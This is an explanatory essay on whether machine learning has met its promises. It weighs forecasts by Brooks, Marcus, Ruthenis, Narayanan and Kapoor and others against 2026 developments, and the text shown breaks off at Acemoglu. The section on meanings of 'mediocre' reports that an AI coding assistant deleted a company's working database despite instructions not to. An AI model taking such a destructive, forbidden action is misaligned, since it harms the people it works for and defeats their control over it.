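# Has machine learning delivered on its promises, and will it stay mediocre for the next thirty years?

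## What was promised and how to judge delivery

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their behaviour by fitting adjustable numbers to data, rather than by following rules a programmer writes by hand. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM whose program learned to play checkers, coined the term in 1959. Speech recognition, machine translation, film recommendations and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it. Its builders have made large promises since the beginning, and critics have complained for nearly as long that the results fall short. Who is right depends a good deal on what the builders promised and what would count as delivering it.

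### How training works

Suppose a program estimates the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by a number, *w*. This number starts at an arbitrary value, say $2,000 per square metre, so the program estimates $200,000 for a flat of 100 square metres that sold for $300,000. The training procedure works out whether raising or lowering *w* would shrink the error, raises *w* slightly, and goes on to the next flat. Each step replaces *w* with *w* − η × (slope of the error with respect to *w*), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough flats, *w* settles near a value that fits the market, without anyone having to supply that value.

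Current systems do this with billions of such numbers, which engineers call weights. Deep learning, the dominant method since about 2012, arranges them in a neural network, which has many layers of simple connected units. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training finds the features that each layer detects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of image recognition, where the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

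The idea took a long time to work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) traces it from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, through the version that became standard around 1960, to 2012, when deep networks replaced older methods of labelling images. People declared it dead many times in between. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, came about a decade later.

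A large language model is a deep-learning system that developers first train to predict text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in 2025 such models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

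An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal, rather than giving a single reply as a chatbot does, and uses tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. Agents matter to the argument about promises because most paid work requires a long series of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so developers have to test it. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets people compare systems. Benchmark scores supply much of the evidence that the field is advancing quickly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which strong results in controlled tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

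### Four kinds of promise

In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth forecast that machines would soon take over the work of doctors, lawyers and financial experts. John Horgan, the science writer who edited the article containing that forecast, recalls it in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2020). He also cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that AI will add more than $15 trillion to world output by 2030. These claims are very different from a claim that a program can pass a law exam. Four measures distinguish them: capability (whether the system can do the task at all), reliability (how often it succeeds), adoption (who uses it, and how much) and economic effect (what changes in output and jobs).

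Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, make similar distinctions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing a method from building products with it, from a person's or firm's decision to use those products, and from the slow spread of that use through society. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods may not lead to widespread use for decades. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap" that keeps impressive methods from becoming dependable products.

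An average score conceals that gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* for that task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over all tasks. Two agents can both score 50% on a benchmark and differ completely on this measure. If one always succeeds at the same half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance at every task, *p* is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. An employer can give the first agent the half of the work it does well, but has to check every job the second one does, which may cost as much as doing the work. The paper also tests whether agents cope with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether their stated confidence tracks their success. It found that accuracy rose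 noticeably faster than reliability across 15 models released over two years.

Counting users without counting hours of use can give a misleading picture of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most of them used it infrequently, so it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The number of users has grown a great deal since then (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at almost a billion worldwide), but that number doesn't measure how much people's work has changed.

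A system can do well on capability and adoption and still fail on economic effect. Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check, did so in the United States. Early studies were promising, and regulators approved the first such product in 1998. At first, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of mammograms, according to Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. Then Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists were reading 74% of Medicare screening mammograms with the software, at a cost of over $400 million a year. By 2016 more than 92% of American digital mammography facilities had it. Yet a comparison covering 271 radiologists and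 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009 found that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy.

Part of the trouble may be how people read the output. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a program catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy women, then a flagged woman has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gave 28 radiologists problems of this kind, and their estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. The radiologists saw no mammograms, so the experiment differs from clinical practice, but it shows how an accurate program can lead to poor judgements.

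Results were somewhat better in Britain, where a large trial found that one radiologist with the software did about as well as two without it. That could save labour in a system where two people read each scan. The software of that period also relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, an approach that deep networks have since outperformed in image recognition generally. The American case shows only that even near-universal use is poor evidence of benefit when someone pays people to use a technology.

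### Three meanings of "mediocre"

People who call machine learning mediocre may mean that it performs a task poorly, that it performs it unreliably, or that it is capable enough but has little economic value. People switch between these claims without noticing, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

Weakness is a lack of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems excelled at graduate-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture, and that robots they controlled could not yet do basic housework. Such weaknesses tend not to last, since a new model may remove them within months. Unreliability is a separate problem that can affect capable systems too. In an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. The assistant could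 clearly write and run code, and more coding skill would not by itself have prevented the deletion.

An experiment by the research group METR (2026) bears on the third sense. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, though the tools could write working code. METR began a larger study with newer tools that August, but a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small, and METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to the current effect. The slowdown therefore applies to early 2025 and should not be assumed to hold for the tools of late 2026.

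In March 2025, Tressie McMillan Cottom, a professor at the University of North Carolina, put the complaint in everyday terms by calling AI "mid", slang for mediocre. "We are using AI to make mediocre improvements, such as emailing more," she wrote in an essay that appeared first in the *New York Times* and then in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The tech fantasy that powers AI is running on fumes*. She compared AI to self-service checkouts and to airport face scanners that have not shortened the queues, and linked it to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technologies.

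She mainly questions whether AI is worthwhile, though she also mentions bugs and poor performance. She grants that it can save lives in expert hands, for instance by spotting patterns in radiology scans. But she argues that a faster reading helps only a patient who has a doctor to act on it, and that most people use the technology for meal plans and unwanted emails. A better model would not obviously answer her criticism. Evidence that ordinary workers get substantially more done might, and so might evidence that expert uses such as radiology have become common.

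### Why dates and wording matter

Hayes-Roth's forecast had no date, so strictly speaking it could never be proved wrong. When Horgan asked him about it years later, he conceded that AI had not lived up to expectations. The $15 trillion estimate is easier to check because it gives an amount and a year, but checking it will still require estimating what world output in 2030 would have been without AI.

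Brooks has tried to make his own forecasts easier to score. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of forecasts, each labelled "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Some labels are riskier than others. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given year, so a late arrival never counts against it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) Brooks calls his forecasts for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to eventually mark them as not wrong.

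He has also had to add a category for things that arrive in a different form than promised. By "flying car" he meant a vehicle that drives on roads and flies, but companies now use the phrase for electric aircraft with several rotors and no wheels. Driverless taxis that call on remote human helpers raise the same problem. Such substitutes may satisfy customers, but they don't prove the original forecasts right.

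Forecasting questions can have the opposite problem, when a precise test stands in for a much larger idea. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when machines will reach "human-machine intelligence parity". The question defines parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, which is unsurprising under that definition, but it is little evidence of whether machines will be able to do a lawyer's job by then.

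A recent promise from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how much the wording of a promise can matter. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke about automating research, which Harvey (2025) reported as a plan in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. Altman's own words, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, were softer. He thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

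By that definition OpenAI delivered on time, as has happened with few promises in this field's history. Someone who took "intern" to mean a junior colleague who notices a problem nobody has yet defined could reasonably withhold judgement, because the definition does not cover that. It also does not establish whether OpenAI delivered by the economic yardstick. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which shows striking adoption but does not measure how much more research got done.

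A fair assessment holds forecasters to their original wording and separates predictions that came true late from those that have not come true. Anyone who changes the definitions afterwards can make almost any forecast seem correct, including a sceptical one.

### Who holds which view

Brooks has argued most persistently that the technology itself will stay limited for decades. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus and the writer Erik Larson were making related arguments by 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that machine learning works but will change the economy slowly, and Acemoglu expects its economic effects to be modest. A third camp believes machine learning has exceeded expectations and will transform the world well within thirty years. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, belongs to this camp. *AI 2027* takes the same view and presents a scenario of very rapid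 progress. In a guide that daily.dev summarises, Narayanan and Kapoor treat this scenario as the worldview opposed to their own.

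## The view that the technology itself will stay limited for decades

Rodney Brooks, who has worked on AI and robotics since 1976, has expressed his doubts as predictions that others can check, with dates running to 2050. He argues that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and that people who confuse them make bad forecasts.

Brooks says a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush often follows, with improvements to the idea every six months or so. Hype moves much faster. He saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later almost every AI advertisement was for agents. Even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to deploy, because some firms wait to see how others fare and some don't want to change how they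 work. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Reshaping an economy takes even longer. Domestic electricity, air travel and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of large-scale use.

Brooks judges how soon a technology will arrive by how much of it already exists. If nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, or if only prototypes exist, it is a long way off. If people already use versions of it at scale, it may come fairly soon, provided anyone wants it. He admits that even this test can be too optimistic. Engineers had defined IPv6, a replacement for the internet's overcrowded address system, by 1996, and by his method, he would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, it carried between under 2% and just over 20% of traffic,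 depending on the type of traffic.

Some recent history fits the scheme badly. Generative AI gained almost a billion users, many of them light users, within a few years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Brooks expects hardware to spread more slowly than software, yet SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket launched 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches by the end of 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he failed to foresee that growth, which he puts at 38% a year.

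A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his examples. His warning about wishful thinking is fair, but he offered no measurements of whether the cycles have shortened.

### The predictions of 2018

*My Dated Predictions* (2018) has three tables, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. Brooks promised to review them every January until 2050. Some entries have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date. He expected AI to advance through "point solutions", programs that do one thing well, with no general intelligence for a very long time. He wrote that researchers were less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, and added that he had made the number up.

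By July 2026 Brooks had 19 predictions left to score, seven of them about AI and robotics. Robot hands with real dexterity should become generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, which makes two entries. A robot that can get around almost any American home should go on sale no earlier than 2030 at a high price and 2035 at an affordable one. The remaining three concern minds:

- an AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030;
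- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048;
- a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or that understands humans as a six-year-old does, not before 2050.

Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas the AI systems of 2018 started every day the same way. He wrote that year that he would need a whole new post to explain the mouse prediction, and that note was still in the January 2026 table, so nobody else can say what would fulfil it. The dog prediction has a similar problem. One reader pointed out in 2018 that the word "seems" would let developers use short cuts, and thought people could have a pet-like relationship with a robot within five years.

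### How well the scoring holds up

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In July he marked seven more as correct or safe before their deadlines. In two of them, he had forecast that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry parcels from a van into a house. He had still seen no dependable demonstration of even one of the care tasks. These are successes for a forecaster whose readers had thought him very pessimistic.

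The labels helped him, though. The AI table contains 20 separate dates. Thirteen are "no earlier than" and one is "not in my lifetime", so slow progress can only prove them right. Five are "by" dates, but three of those are for what academics and journalists would be saying about deep learning by 2020. The other two are for the hands, where he added "I hope!", and for a new "next big thing" in AI. Under the same rules, a forecaster who labeled every machine in the table "not in my lifetime" would also have done well.

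His forecast for electric cars has the same weakness as his dates for Mars. He predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and he counts this as correct, although their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

The one remaining date in the AI table has no label, and he counts it as a miss. He expected a conversational agent that keeps long-term context, and does not fall into recognisable patterns, to be in use by 2025. In his view, ChatGPT met the second condition, but it had no lasting memory beyond the text it was given. He now thinks such an agent needs some form of memory for past episodes and probably continuous updating of the model. The 2018 wording did not require any particular kind of memory, so a more lenient judge might count the prediction as correct.

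He judges some of his forecasts more strictly than others. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service able to stop anywhere within a limited area would not arrive before 2032. Waymo was running something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that, but he does not count it because remote staff help the cars. He had also predicted that such services would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and in July 2026 he decided to count remotely assisted taxis for that forecast. He expects it to prove correct whether or not they count.

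Brooks was more optimistic about the "next big thing". In 2018 he predicted that it would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers were already publishing papers on it. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

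However, Brooks predicted something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. When a reader he addressed as Yann objected in 2018 that deep learning would not go away, Brooks answered that he meant the hype would collapse and shift to something new. On that reading, he was right about the timing. But he would have to mark the prediction wrong if he read "beyond deep learning" as strictly as he reads "driverless".

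### Brooks's predictions to 2036

In March 2025, Brooks made five more predictions, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, about what will happen by 1 January 2036. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to stand near, unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He also expects useful quantum computers to simulate physical systems, and America's self-driving car business to depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

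Brooks's other two predictions are about machine learning. Today's networks still use a model of the neuron from 1960. Training the largest now costs billions of dollars and storing one takes over a terabyte, so researchers have a strong incentive to find something better. Brooks expects several alternatives by 2036 but no clear winner. He also thinks successful language model products will be able to show which data led to which output, and that developers will surround the models with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in".

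He reasons that a model trained to predict text produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he first asked ChatGPT for help moving a program to Apple's M1 chips, it gave him library calls that had convincing names but did not exist. He acknowledges "real progress" in coding assistants since then, and presents it as an example of what boxing in can do. His prediction therefore allows for language models becoming very useful. It will also be hard to score, because "pathetic" and "key" have no agreed threshold.

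### Why networks might fail outside their training

Gary Marcus, who has studied both human and artificial intelligence, thinks the problem lies in neural networks themselves. In an interview with Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*, he described neural networks, as usually used, as function approximators, which fit a curve to examples. A program fitted to the prices of flats between 30 and 150 square metres may estimate the price of a 90-square-metre flat well but give an absurd price for a castle. If language models work the same way, they should do well on inputs close to their training data but be unreliable on others.

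One of Marcus's favourite examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In 2025 Apple researchers found that language models trained to reason solved it with few discs but failed with many. Marcus cites the result again in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* as support for hybrid systems.

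The puzzle needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes would finish the three-disc version 99% of the time, but the ten-disc version only 36% of the time. Failure on the larger puzzle could therefore come from a small chance of error repeated over many moves, and does not prove that the model lacks the method. Such failure is still a serious weakness for anyone who wants long jobs done without supervision, and a conventional program of a few lines avoids it.

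In 2022 Marcus declared that deep learning was hitting a wall. The headline of his February 2025 article in Fortune was narrower, saying that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Scaling means using larger networks, more data and more computing power. The narrower claim is easier to defend because developers have since relied heavily on other methods, including reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning. Gains from those methods don't refute it, but they count against the idea that deep learning as a whole has hit a wall, since the systems that improved are still deep networks.

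Marcus's best argument is that computers can generate and check training data in some fields but not others, so he expects progress to be uneven. A computer can generate endless mathematics problems and check the answers, and in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025) he accepts that this brought considerable gains in mathematics and programming. Nobody can do the same for the effects of a 30% tariff or the course of a drone war between India and Pakistan, because there is no way to check the answers in advance.

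### The bear case

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion from using the models. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis argues that they are competent only at problems whose solutions appear in their training data and at a narrow range of problems close to them. Ruthenis thinks people overestimate how far models generalise because they have a poor idea of what that data contains. A person who can do one task can nearly always do a very similar one, while a model may excel at the first and fail at the second.

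Users also do some of the thinking without noticing. In a brainstorming session, a person picks the good suggestions, ignores the rest, and credits the model with the result. Ruthenis argues that models left alone choose the good ideas no more often than chance. The weakness shows in long projects, because a worker has to stay on course after the situation no longer resembles any familiar template.

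Ruthenis drew several predictions from this. Larger models would bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements" and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. Reinforcement learning would make models reliable in fixed settings but would not generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check. Reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. By the 2030s, language models would be no more than useful tools throughout the economy.

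Ruthenis expected a period of mediocrity much shorter than thirty years. He thought that few major insights were missing and that someone would probably find them within 5 to 15 years. He predicted that, by default, everyone would die within a year of that. Marcus also said in 2025 that he could not promise that AGI was more than ten years away. Both doubt that current methods will be enough, which is compatible with a sudden advance once better methods arrive. Of these writers, only Brooks offers a timetable that runs for decades.

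Ruthenis predicts that more computing time for reasoning will not solve mathematics, but adds that if mathematics is solved, the consequences are impossible to estimate and the essay's other predictions might fail.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2032

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, programmer Taylor Gordon Lunt (2025) responded to the *AI 2027* scenario by listing things that would still be untrue at the end of 2027. Lunt expects that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders, that useful humanoid robots will exist only as demonstrations, and that experts will broadly agree that language models have levelled off. Lunt also makes a few optimistic predictions, such as AI that can beat a wide variety of video games it has never played.

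Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, which connects distant ideas and produces good jokes and scientific breakthroughs. He argues that language models are bad at deep thinking because of their architecture. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, passes information through 96 layers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so it cannot complete a calculation that needs more than 96 consecutive steps before the next token. For example, if you start with 27 and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you reach 1 after 111 steps. GPT-3 could give that count immediately only if it had memorised it.

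A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token allows another pass through the layers. Lunt calls this a hack, and compares it to solving a problem while forgetting everything about it every ten seconds except one written word. That exaggerates the memory loss, because each new pass in these models can also use the internal results computed for earlier tokens. A model still has to work through long chains of thought partly in writing, which may suit some problems badly. This is a reason to expect inefficiency, but it doesn't establish a limit on what models can do.

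Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median expectation, and that the scenario had been faster than about 80% of the futures he considered likely. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, asked Lunt by what date he saw a 50% chance of superhuman AI coders, Lunt said 2050 and called the guess "essentially worthless".

Marcus used arithmetic to argue against the same scenario. If it needs eight separate developments, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. But the developments are not independent, because AI that was very good at AI research would make the later ones more likely. If the first had a 5% chance and each of the others a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the result would be about one in 2,560, ten million times higher. Both calculations cover only one detailed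 scenario. Many other routes could lead to very capable AI, and a low probability for this one is little evidence about how likely they are.

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) makes the boldest forecast, putting the chance well below 0.1%. Bouchard sets a high bar for AGI, which must match humans in reliability, creativity, coping with new situations and how few examples it needs to learn from. Bouchard argues that benchmarks are poor evidence of these abilities because their designers choose tasks that a computer can mark, and that tool use and long sequences of actions are harder to learn because there is no equivalent of the internet's text to train on. The post also relies on METR's early-2025 experiment with programmers, which predates current tools.

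Bouchard was "upwards of 95%" confident in the estimate, which leaves up to a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong. If that chance is 5%, and the true chance in those cases is 10%, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, six times the stated maximum.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used recent history to make this objection. He pointed out that in 2018 only a paper or two dealt with language models of the modern kind, and anyone who had described what they would do seven years later would have sounded absurd. Bouchard answered that seven years of rapid progress had still not produced AGI. That is true, but Byrnes needed only to show that seven years is long enough for great surprises, and therefore too long to predict with such extreme confidence.

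### What 2026 has decided

The strongest evidence against these forecasts comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and in September, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, another solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

| Claim made in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
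|---|---|
| Marcus: agents that truly advance AI research are unlikely by the end of 2025 | Probably right. OpenAI announced its more modest "research intern" in September 2026. |
| Marcus: such agents will probably stay in a demonstration and debugging phase "for years" | Wrong about use. OpenAI's research staff were relying heavily on agents by August 2026. |
| Ruthenis: reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics. |
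| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond easily checked tasks | Disputed. Mathematical proofs cannot settle it, because they are checkable. |
| Lunt: at the end of 2027 AI still makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Already wrong if mathematics counts as science. |
| Bouchard: no AGI by 2032 | Open, but the supporting remark that language models had made no novel discovery is out of date. |

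The results may trigger Ruthenis's escape clause, depending on what "solved" means. Mathematicians still have open problems, but solving a Millennium Prize Problem goes well beyond the "marginally" harder puzzles Ruthenis saw in earlier progress. Someone who held the bear case in 2025 should be much less confident in it now.

Marcus has kept to his argument about checking. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the Erdős result "clearly impressive" and told readers to look at the fine print. In a post on X the same year, he wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on highly verifiable mathematics automatically carries over to everything else, and complained that nobody knew how many attempts had failed. Failed attempts do not make a checked proof less correct, but they matter a great deal in work where no checker exists,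 because a person has to find the one good answer among the bad ones.

Marcus has lately written more about money. After technology shares fell sharply in early November 2026, he suggested that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". Ruthenis had refused to predict when such a crash would come, expecting AI companies to have enough cash and conviction to keep investment flowing for a very long time. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so a fall in them is only weak evidence about what the models can do.

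## The view that machine learning is useful but its effects are modest or slow

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could keep improving quickly and still take decades to change the economy. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore hardly affect their argument, though they count against predictions that the technology would stall. Interest in their work rose in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told new readers that a weak model was no reason to agree with them. They expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they don't think a breakthrough is evidence against their view either. Testing it requires evidence about how people use AI and what they gain from it.

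### Four stages with different speeds

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, with people still controlling it and spending more and more of their working time directing and checking it. A contributor to an online forum worried in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* that the label hides how much change the view allows, since it seems to include something like AGI within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree about the label, and say that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology".

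Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give each stage its own example, its own kind of evidence and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Unreliability, and the last details of a working product |
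| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and habits have to change |

The later stages can hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that developers have used up what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which requires people to put it to work first.

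Narayanan and Kapoor think those who claim record-breaking adoption confuse offering people a model, which can happen overnight, with getting them to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

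Reasoning models are weaker evidence for slow adoption than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor say that GPT-5 dramatically increased the use of such models by choosing automatically when to reason. A change to one product thus removed an obstacle that had seemed to be people's slowness to change their habits.

More recent evidence still fits their view fairly well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and a compounding revolution that could take a century in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026). In November, Vinsel (2026) wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were taking up generative AI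 "in the most normal way imaginable". Lambert and Vinsel are giving impressions, though, and the Federal Reserve paper rests mostly on work finished in June.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan compares machine learning to the electrification of factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts how the economist Paul David used the same case in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

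A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron shafts along the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Electric power went on sale in 1882, and engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s. But the first owners to switch just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. *Power, Progress & Parallel* describes such a factory around 1895. It still had the shafts and belts, and a breakdown anywhere could still stop the whole floor.

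In the early 1900s owners began to divide their factories into zones, each with its own motor, and later they gave each machine a motor. Machines no longer had to line up with a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Much of the gain came from this new layout, which managers had to invent and pay for. Electricity supplied 5% of power in 1900, 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong cites David's finding that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise.

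Steam power also took time to have an effect. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot for writing letters, but keeps every form and approval, is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with a single large electric motor and kept its old layout. The insurer might gain much more by letting software settle simple claims from start to finish and moving its staff to disputed ones. It would then have to change its staff's roles, its rules and who is responsible for mistakes.

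The comparison with electricity gives only a vague timetable. Electricity reached 5% of power 18 years after it went on sale and about half after 38 years. At the same pace, AI would reach those points in 2030 and 2050 counting from the deep networks of 2012, or in 2040 and 2060 counting from ChatGPT. AI may be spreading faster, partly because an office can change its software without putting up a new building. AI use already took up possibly a few percent of American working hours in 2024, although hours of use and shares of power are different measures.

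The history of electricity also doesn't support a forecast of lasting mediocrity, because electricity did eventually transform manufacturing. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of invention. The light bulb raised output per hour, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had light bulbs. The dynamo, which generates electricity, raised growth for much longer. They consider it an open question how much generative AI will speed up innovation itself.

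### Whether electricity is the right comparison

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 post, accepts much of this history and says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". It says earlier technologies gave people better tools to use with their minds, whereas AI can do some of the thinking.

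In the factory example, an electric motor could not work out a better floor plan, so owners had to wait until people did. An AI system that could do the work of managers and engineers might plan much of its own adoption. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs.

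In a related objection, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They replied that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so better design cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In many workplaces, earlier software has already sped up the easy steps, and regulation or other constraints hold back the rest. In a lawsuit, faster drafting may simply let both sides produce more documents.

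Their reply is convincing where a law or a public body holds back adoption. It is weaker where a new company can start without old equipment, old routines or staff to retrain, and can take customers from firms that adapt slowly. Such a company would still need licences, trust and software that works, but it could skip much of the reorganisation that took factories decades. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This matters more now that OpenAI's staff use AI agents for research every day.

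### So-so automation

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, thinks the gains will be small as well as slow. One of his reasons is that a machine can replace a worker without saving much money.

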